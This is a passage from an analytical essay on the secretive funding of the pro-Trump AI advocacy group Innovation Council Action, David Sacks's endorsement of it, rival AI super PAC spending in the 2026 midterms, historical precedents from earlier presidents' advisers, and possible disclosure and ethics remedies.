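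The evidence about Innovation Council Action is less direct. Much of it comes from *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, an investigation Model Republic published on 16 November. The Midas Project, an advocacy group critical of the AI companies, runs Model Republic. Its reporter, Philip Dowdell, found at least two dozen AI-related campaigns on X that appeared to be the work of Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer marketing firm. More than 80 influencers took part over more than a year, and most of their posts did not mention payment.

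Dowdell identified the campaigns from the links in the posts. Influencers posted shortened links to articles. When a reader clicked on one, the browser usually went first to an address at mycreator.studio, which recorded a code for the influencer and the campaign, and then to the article. The reader would barely notice the detour, but it allowed someone to count the clicks each influencer produced.

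Tracking clicks is routine online, so it matters more who ran mycreator.studio. Dowdell had two main reasons to think it was Urban Legend. First, WIRED had identified another web address that the firm used in a 2022 report, and links to it had already passed through mycreator.studio in 2021. Second, many of the tracked links led to pages whose addresses listed "urban_legend" as the source of the visitor, and none listed a different source without also listing Urban Legend. This is strong circumstantial evidence. Urban Legend declined to comment.

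The evidence that the influencers were paid is also fairly strong. In terms archived in December 2023, Urban Legend promised creators fees for "conversions", such as clicks, sign-ups or donations. One influencer who had shared more than a hundred of the tracked links posted an invitation to become "a paid influencer", with a referral link to the firm. But Dowdell had no payment records for the AI posts and called them only "likely" paid.

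It is much less certain that Innovation Council Action was the client. Model Republic connects the group to some of the campaigns partly because the campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, its senior policy adviser. The group had an obvious reason to pay for that, but so did anyone else who liked Schachtel's arguments or published the articles. The codes Dowdell describes identify the influencer and the campaign, but not the client. He had better evidence for Build American AI, because one post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named the nonprofit.

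Hashim cites an earlier Midas Project article with evidence suggesting that a paid campaign amplified some of the group's social media videos. If that is right, it points to the group more directly, because few others would have a reason to pay to promote its videos. Someone else, such as a donor or an ally, could still have paid.

The campaigns should not all be attributed to the group, because Urban Legend has many clients, sometimes with conflicting aims. Three of the AI articles it promoted took a cautious or pro-safety view. Several campaigns supported Nvidia's interests, including its chip sales to China, on which the group has no known public position.

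Even if the group paid for everything Dowdell found, the cost was probably a small part of $100 million. If each of 80 influencers earned a hypothetical $1,000 from each of 24 campaigns, the total would be about $1.9 million, before Urban Legend's fee.

### How the rival groups spent their money

The rival groups left much clearer records. The table gives the totals known by 2 November 2026, the day before the election. The totals come from *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), and the findings for Innovation Council Action come from Transformer.

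| Group | Known funding | Known payments |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $125 million from Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | About $52 million, including $20 million each to a super PAC for Democrats and one for Republicans |
| Public First Action | $40 million from Anthropic, with other donors undisclosed | $24.3 million to three super PACs |
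| Innovation Council Action | None disclosed | None found |

These totals don't cover the last weeks of the campaign, which the committees reported later. They also leave out Meta, whose political committees work mainly in state elections and report to state authorities. The Campaign Legal Center put the AI industry's donations to its super PACs and dark money groups at more than $180 million by late September, but outsiders can't count undisclosed donations.

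Public First Action is the most useful comparison because it is a 501(c)(4) like Innovation Council Action, yet its gifts to super PACs are easy to find in federal records. If Innovation Council Action had given super PACs similar amounts during the spring and summer, Transformer should have found similar records.

Public First Action is not very open about its own funding, though. In April one of its leaders, the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, told Axios that it had more than $50 million on hand. Anthropic, its only disclosed donor, had given $20 million by then, so at least $30 million probably came from undisclosed donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* argues that this secrecy weakens the group's complaint that its opponents are trying to buy the election.

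Anthropic has stipulated that its money may not go to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). That restriction has less effect than it seems to, because if Anthropic's donation pays for staff and policy work, Public First Action can use more of its other donations for campaigns.

Sledge calculated that the two best-known AI networks, Leading the Future and Public First, together spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Innovation Council Action had promised about twice that amount. The two networks spent $21.3 million of their total for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, in a Democratic primary in New York. Bores, whom Public First's side supported, lost to Micah Lasher.

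The AI groups became more cautious before the general election. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and Leading the Future was spending modestly, mostly in safe seats. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become, especially because of data centers and the threat to jobs.

Innovation Council Action may have held back for the same reason. But this explains its absence in the fall better than its absence in the spring, when its rivals were spending heavily. In June, Transformer suggested that the group might be waiting to help whoever won the Republican primaries. Its donors may also have promised money and not delivered it, or the group may have announced the $100 million as a target before raising it. Nobody outside the group has the evidence to choose between these explanations.

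### The midterm result

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on 3 November. Transformer wrote afterward, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and groups favoring AI safety had done well, but that AI had decided few votes except in some local races and ballot measures.

The results are hard to interpret as a judgment on AI because many of the ads weren't about it. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the groups often left AI out. Leading the Future's money paid for one ad praising a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA" and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Either ad could have persuaded voters without their learning that an AI group had paid for it.

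Nobody has identified a candidate that Innovation Council Action spent money to help or oppose, so no election result can be attributed to it. Republicans might have done slightly better if it had spent what it promised. Even $48 million, divided among a dozen close House races, would have bought $4 million of advertising in each. But spending on political advertising had passed $11 billion by late October, and the Democrats' margins were too wide for a few more Republican wins to have changed who controlled Congress.

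## Should a presidential adviser promote election spending?

Advisers to Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden had all supported outside political groups before Sacks endorsed one, so his endorsement was not unusual in itself. The strongest objection is that he encouraged companies that want things from the government to fund a group that hides its donors. Advisers have a right to take part in politics, and groups on the other side of the AI debate also use secret money, but neither fact justifies the secrecy. A president could fix much of the problem without a new law by letting advisers endorse only groups that name their donors, a condition Obama's campaign set in 2012.

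### How earlier advisers supported outside groups

| Group | Adviser and post | What the adviser did | Did donors' names become public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities USA Action, 2012 | David Plouffe, senior adviser to Obama | Attended a fundraiser | Yes |
| America First Policies, 2017 | Katie Walsh, deputy chief of staff to Trump | Left the White House to join it | No |
| Building Back Together, 2021 | Anita Dunn, senior adviser to Biden | Gave it her blessing and explained its role to a reporter | Only if the donor chose |
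| Elon Musk's groups, 2025 | Musk, special government employee leading DOGE | Funded them and campaigned in person | Some did |
| Innovation Council Action, 2026 | Sacks, co-chair of PCAST and former AI czar | Endorsed it in a statement | No |

Two former White House aides started Priorities USA Action, a super PAC, to help re-elect Obama. In July 2011 his campaign said that neither the president nor his aides would raise money for super PACs (quoted in Bowers, 2012, *Obama campaign says officials will now appear at super PAC fundraisers*). The campaign reversed this position in February 2012. Its manager, Jim Messina, wrote that Democrats could not "unilaterally disarm" while Republicans benefited from unlimited spending.

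The White House set limits on the new policy. Officials would appear only at events for groups that disclosed their donors and would not directly ask for money, according to Roll Call's *Cabinet Members a Super PAC No-Show* (2012). Obama himself would not attend these events. The campaign also declined to support the super PAC's sister nonprofit, which could keep its donors secret. Fred Wertheimer of the reform group Democracy 21 called the independence of such super PACs "a complete fantasy" in the Los Angeles Times' *Obama’s embrace of ‘super PAC’ will test his base of donors* (2012). HuffPost's *Obama Broke Super PAC Pledge During Campaign* later reported, citing a book, that the president had not kept to the limits himself.

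Trump's allies dropped the disclosure condition. Six of his former campaign aides founded America First Policies, a 501(c)(4), in January 2017, according to FactCheck.org's profile *America First Policies* (2018). Walsh joined that spring, after Trump's health care bill failed. White House officials complained that outside groups had pressured lawmakers to oppose the bill and that no pro-Trump group had pushed back. "We didn't have air cover," said Reince Priebus, the chief of staff, according to Bykowicz's Associated Press report *Top aide to President Donald Trump leaves administration* (2017). Budowich later made much the same move, from deputy chief of staff to head of a nonprofit promoting the president's policies.

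The group worked closely with the White House. Its officials met Trump's advisers there in October 2017 to plan a campaign for his tax bill. By April 2018, it had spent more than $1.9 million on congressional races. In March 2018, Trump dined with some of its leaders and with wealthy donors. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the White House called this a dinner with donors but not a fundraiser. The watchdog Common Cause accused Trump and the group of illegally coordinating their fundraising, but the group said it kept "high walls" between its work and the White House, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s private dinner out raises campaign finance concerns*.

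In May 2019 Trump's campaign named the nonprofit's allied super PAC, America First Action, as the "one approved outside non-campaign group". Lawyers at the Federal Election Commission thought this was an illegal request for donations above the federal limits. Two Republican commissioners, Cooksey and Dickerson, voted to drop the case. They argued in their *Statement of Reasons* that the rule was unclear and that the campaign was mainly warning supporters about scams. Sacks's statement was milder than the campaign's because he didn't say that Innovation Council Action was the only approved group.

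Biden's allies adopted the Trump model with some restrictions. Their 501(c)(4), Building Back Together, ran advertisements for the president's agenda. It refused money from corporations, registered lobbyists and the oil and gas industry, and let other donors decide whether to be named, according to Axios' *Pro-Biden group won’t disclose donors* (2021). In the Washington Examiner's *Biden allies to launch ‘dark money’ group with White House blessing* (2021), Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which later criticized Sacks, objected that politicians could learn who was supporting them even when the public could not.

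The pro-Biden group raised $41 million in 2021. That year it paid $3.7 million to Precision Strategies, a public affairs firm that Biden's deputy chief of staff, Jen O'Malley Dillon, had co-founded, according to Axios' *A pro-Biden dark money group is slowing down* (2023). Axios did not report whether she still had a stake in the firm. O'Malley Dillon had publicly described the group's role before it launched.

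Musk went much further than any of these advisers. In the spring of 2025, while running DOGE, he tried to get Brad Schimel, a conservative, elected to the Wisconsin Supreme Court. By late March, two groups he funded had spent more than $16.7 million on the race, and he had given $3 million to the state Republican Party, Wisconsin Watch (2025) reported. One of the groups, America PAC, is a super PAC and must name its donors. The other, Building America's Future, is a nonprofit that had previously helped keep Musk's political spending secret, according to *Musk-Linked ‘Dark Money’ Group Got a $75 Million Anonymous Donation* (Shaw, 2025).

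Most of the criticism was about $1 million checks that Musk gave to three voters. Wisconsin's Democratic attorney general sued, calling the plan "a blatant attempt" to break the law against paying people to vote (Wisconsin Department of Justice, *Attorney General Josh Kaul v. Elon Musk and America PAC*, 2025). The courts did not stop Musk, but Schimel still lost by 10 points. In July 2026 a bipartisan state commission found probable cause that Musk broke the law and voted 5-1 to refer the matter to a prosecutor (Bauer, *Elon Musk’s $1 million offers to voters in Wisconsin election*, 2026).

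### What was ordinary and unusual about Sacks's endorsement

Sacks's public role was smaller than Plouffe's or Musk's. Plouffe attended a fundraiser and Musk spent millions, while Sacks offered two sentences of support. A former White House aide ran the group, and it kept its donors secret, but both practices are ordinary.

The group's narrow focus was less common. Innovation Council Action promotes policy on one industry, while America First Policies and Building Back Together promoted a president's program across many subjects, from taxes to infrastructure. Sacks helped write the policy that Innovation Council Action promotes, and he invests in the industry. Two executives from his firm, Craft, later sat on the group's board. The closest parallel is Building Back Together's payments to Precision Strategies, a firm that a serving official had helped found, but nobody has shown that Innovation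 Council Action paid Craft anything.

Sacks's status was also unusual. Plouffe, Dunn and Musk clearly worked for the government when they helped their groups, and Walsh clearly left it. Sacks gave up one post, kept a seat on an advisory council and then welcomed the group's support as "we", without explaining whom he meant. Donors could treat the statement as official even though Sacks could describe it as a private investor's opinion.

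### The case against the endorsement

Critics have attacked the group's secrecy and Sacks's investments, but nobody seems to have published a full argument against the endorsement itself. The closest is a complaint by Brendan Fischer, an election lawyer at the Campaign Legal Center, about Trump's 2018 dinner. Fischer said the dinner "sends a signal to deep-pocketed financial interests" that they could buy influence with secret donations, according to CNBC's *Trump to reportedly dine with key figures in America First Policies*.

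His reasoning applies to Sacks with little change. AI companies want export licenses, permits, contracts and a favorable federal law, and some of their executives will pay to please the officials who can provide them. When someone close to the president publicly endorses a group, those executives learn which payment will please those officials. If this is true, a donation to the group is partly a fee for access, even if nobody asks for one.

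There is some evidence that a president's endorsement helps a group raise money. Priorities USA Action raised $4.4 million in all of 2011. In May 2012, three months after Obama's campaign endorsed it, it raised $4 million in a single month. The election was closer by then, so the endorsement can't explain the whole increase. A Democratic strategist told Roll Call that the largest checks tend to follow long personal courtship and that having Cabinet officials at events might not make much difference.

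The best reply to Fischer's argument is that technology executives already knew how to please Trump, so Sacks's support may have added little. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc. in September 2025, as Popular Information noted, and donors would have known from Budowich's name alone that the new group was on Trump's side. But Brockman's gift is on the public record, so a reporter can compare it with the government's later decisions about OpenAI, which isn't possible for gifts to Innovation Council Action.

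Critics also object that secret donations could hide pressure on lawmakers from voters. Budowich promised to "hold accountable" those who did not stand with the president. For example, a chatbot company could secretly give the group $5 million, and the group could warn a congresswoman that it will oppose her unless she votes to override her state's chatbot law. If she gave in, the group would never need to run an advertisement. Her constituents would see that she changed her mind, but they wouldn't know about the donation and so couldn't ask whether it influenced her.

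Defenders of anonymous giving say donors may need protection from retaliation. The White House official's warning to Leading the Future's donors shows that the danger is real, but donors to a group the administration likes have the least to fear from the administration. They might still fear angry customers or a future Democratic government. Leading the Future's largest donors faced the same risks and gave under their own names.

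One could also object that Sacks mixed expert advice with campaigning, although no one seems to have made this argument about him. PCAST might report, for example, that state AI laws are slowing medical research. A senator would have reason to doubt that the evidence led the council to that conclusion if its co-chair had already endorsed a group that planned to campaign against people who disagreed.

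Sacks could reply that Trump chose him for his views, that nobody mistook him for a neutral scientist, and that an openly partisan adviser misleads fewer people than one who pretends to be neutral. That is a good defense of what he did as czar, but a weaker one for a council whose reports are supposed to carry the authority of all its members. Still, the council was made up almost entirely of technology executives, so it had little reputation for neutrality to lose.

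The Revolving Door Project has pressed the objection about money hardest. In a critical review of Sacks's record, it predicted that PCAST's members would end up "lining their own pockets" with their advice. Its *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) also objected that Sacks had made policy as a temporary employee, while other temporary employees only carry it out. Neither piece is about the endorsement, but the argument about money applies to it too. Innovation Council Action promotes policies that would probably help Sacks's investments, so he was using his influence to raise support for something that could make him richer.

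*Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?* (Shontell, 2025) gives the best answer. Shontell, *Fortune*'s editor-in-chief, doubted that Sacks, with an estimated fortune of $2 billion, had gone to Washington mainly to enrich himself. She accepted that he and his friends would benefit from the administration's AI policy, but called this "probably a small price to pay" for competent advice. Sacks told her that business gives people experience "that you don't get as an academic or at a Think Tank".

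This is a reasonable argument for hiring people from the industry, but a much weaker one for the endorsement. The government could have had all of Sacks's technical knowledge without his support for a campaign group. Shontell also wanted "radical transparency" from anyone close to the president, which is hard to reconcile with supporting a group that won't name its donors.

### The case for the endorsement

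A president needs votes in Congress, and it is normal for advisers to help him get them. Priebus made this argument when he complained about the lack of "air cover" in 2017, and Budowich made it again in 2026 when he said the group existed so that Trump would not have to fight alone. They were right that a president who stays out of the fight leaves lawmakers to hear only from his opponents. But this argument only justifies a campaign for Trump's AI policy, which MAGA Inc. could have run with named donors.

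Sacks also had a right to speak. Musk's lawyers invoked free speech to defend giving $1 million checks to voters, which is much harder to defend than a two-sentence statement. Anyone who wants to punish advisers for praising political groups would have to explain why advisers should have fewer rights than the executives who lobby them. But speaking may still have been unwise. Judges and generals often keep quiet about elections so that people will trust them in their other work, and a presidential adviser could do the same.

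Another point in Sacks's favor is that he endorsed the group openly, under his own name, so critics could respond, though he doesn't appear to have made this argument himself. Quietly steering donors to the group would have been worse. But openness is a weaker defense of his relationship with the group as a whole, because the public learned about his 2025 conversations with Budowich from a newspaper and about the Craft executives on the board from a company filing.

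His supporters could add that the other side does the same. Groups backing Democrats spent about $1.2 billion in dark money on the 2024 election, compared with $664 million for groups backing Republicans, according to a Brennan Center analysis cited by Sludge (2026). On AI, Public First Action keeps most of its donors secret and planned to spend in 50 to 60 races, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Building Back Together defended its secrecy in 2021 by saying it was "playing by the rules of today's system".

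This is a good answer to a Democrat who objects only to Republican dark money, but not to Hauser, whose organization criticized both Biden's allies and Trump's adviser. It also leaves out Sacks's role. No White House adviser is known to have endorsed Public First Action, so its donors had less reason to think a gift would please the administration.

### Possible remedies and what they would cost

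Disclosing donors would address most of the objections about money. In September 2022 Biden urged Congress to pass a bill to end dark money, but it never passed, and Shaw (2024) found that dark money made up half of what Biden's main super PAC was receiving. Such a law might not have covered Innovation Council Action. If it applied only to groups that spend on elections, a group that threatened lawmakers without buying advertisements could still hide its donors.

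A broader law could cover all political advocacy, but it would also expose donors to small and unpopular causes. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, the civil rights group, to hand over its membership list, because members had faced threats and lost jobs. A high donation threshold would expose fewer donors. Hauser suggested that donors who give around $10,000 or more should identify themselves voluntarily, though he called relying on volunteers "a band-aid on a gaping wound". Democratic senators proposed that Biden issue an executive order aimed at federal contractors. It would cover some of the companies with the most to gain from official favor, but not an AI start-up that wants a friendlier law and has no government contract.

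The White House could go back to Obama's condition and let its advisers help only groups that name their donors. If the rule applied to anyone with a presidential appointment, it would have covered Sacks's council seat whether or not the seat made him a federal employee. He could still have praised Trump's AI policy or endorsed a super PAC that promoted it. The main drawback would be political, because a president who adopted the rule alone might lose money to rivals who didn't. Donors could also hide their identity by giving through a second nonprofit, so the rule would need to require groups to name the original source of the money.

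A waiting period would keep former officials out of political groups for perhaps a year. It would have affected Budowich more than Sacks, since Budowich launched the group about six months after leaving the White House and was its public leader. But a ban on endorsements would stop private citizens from speaking about elections, and courts would very likely strike it down. A ban on raising money or taking a paid job with such a group would be more likely to survive. Even that could deter the outside experts whom temporary posts exist to attract, since someone who came to Washington for 130 days might not accept a year of restrictions afterward.

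Congress could also apply the Hatch Act to special government employees at all hours, as it does to regular staff. Musk could still have spent his own money in Wisconsin, because federal employees may donate to campaigns. But the change probably would have barred Sacks from co-hosting the 2025 fundraising dinner for crypto investors, as he reportedly did.

The change would mostly burden people with far less influence. A cancer researcher who spends four days a year on a drug advisory panel could not ask friends to donate to a local congressional candidate at any time during her appointment. Congress could avoid this by covering only advisers who work in the White House or serve more than 60 days a year, a threshold that already triggers stricter conflict-of-interest rules. But the change would have made little difference to Sacks's 29 March statement, because even regular White House staff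 may praise a political group when off duty.
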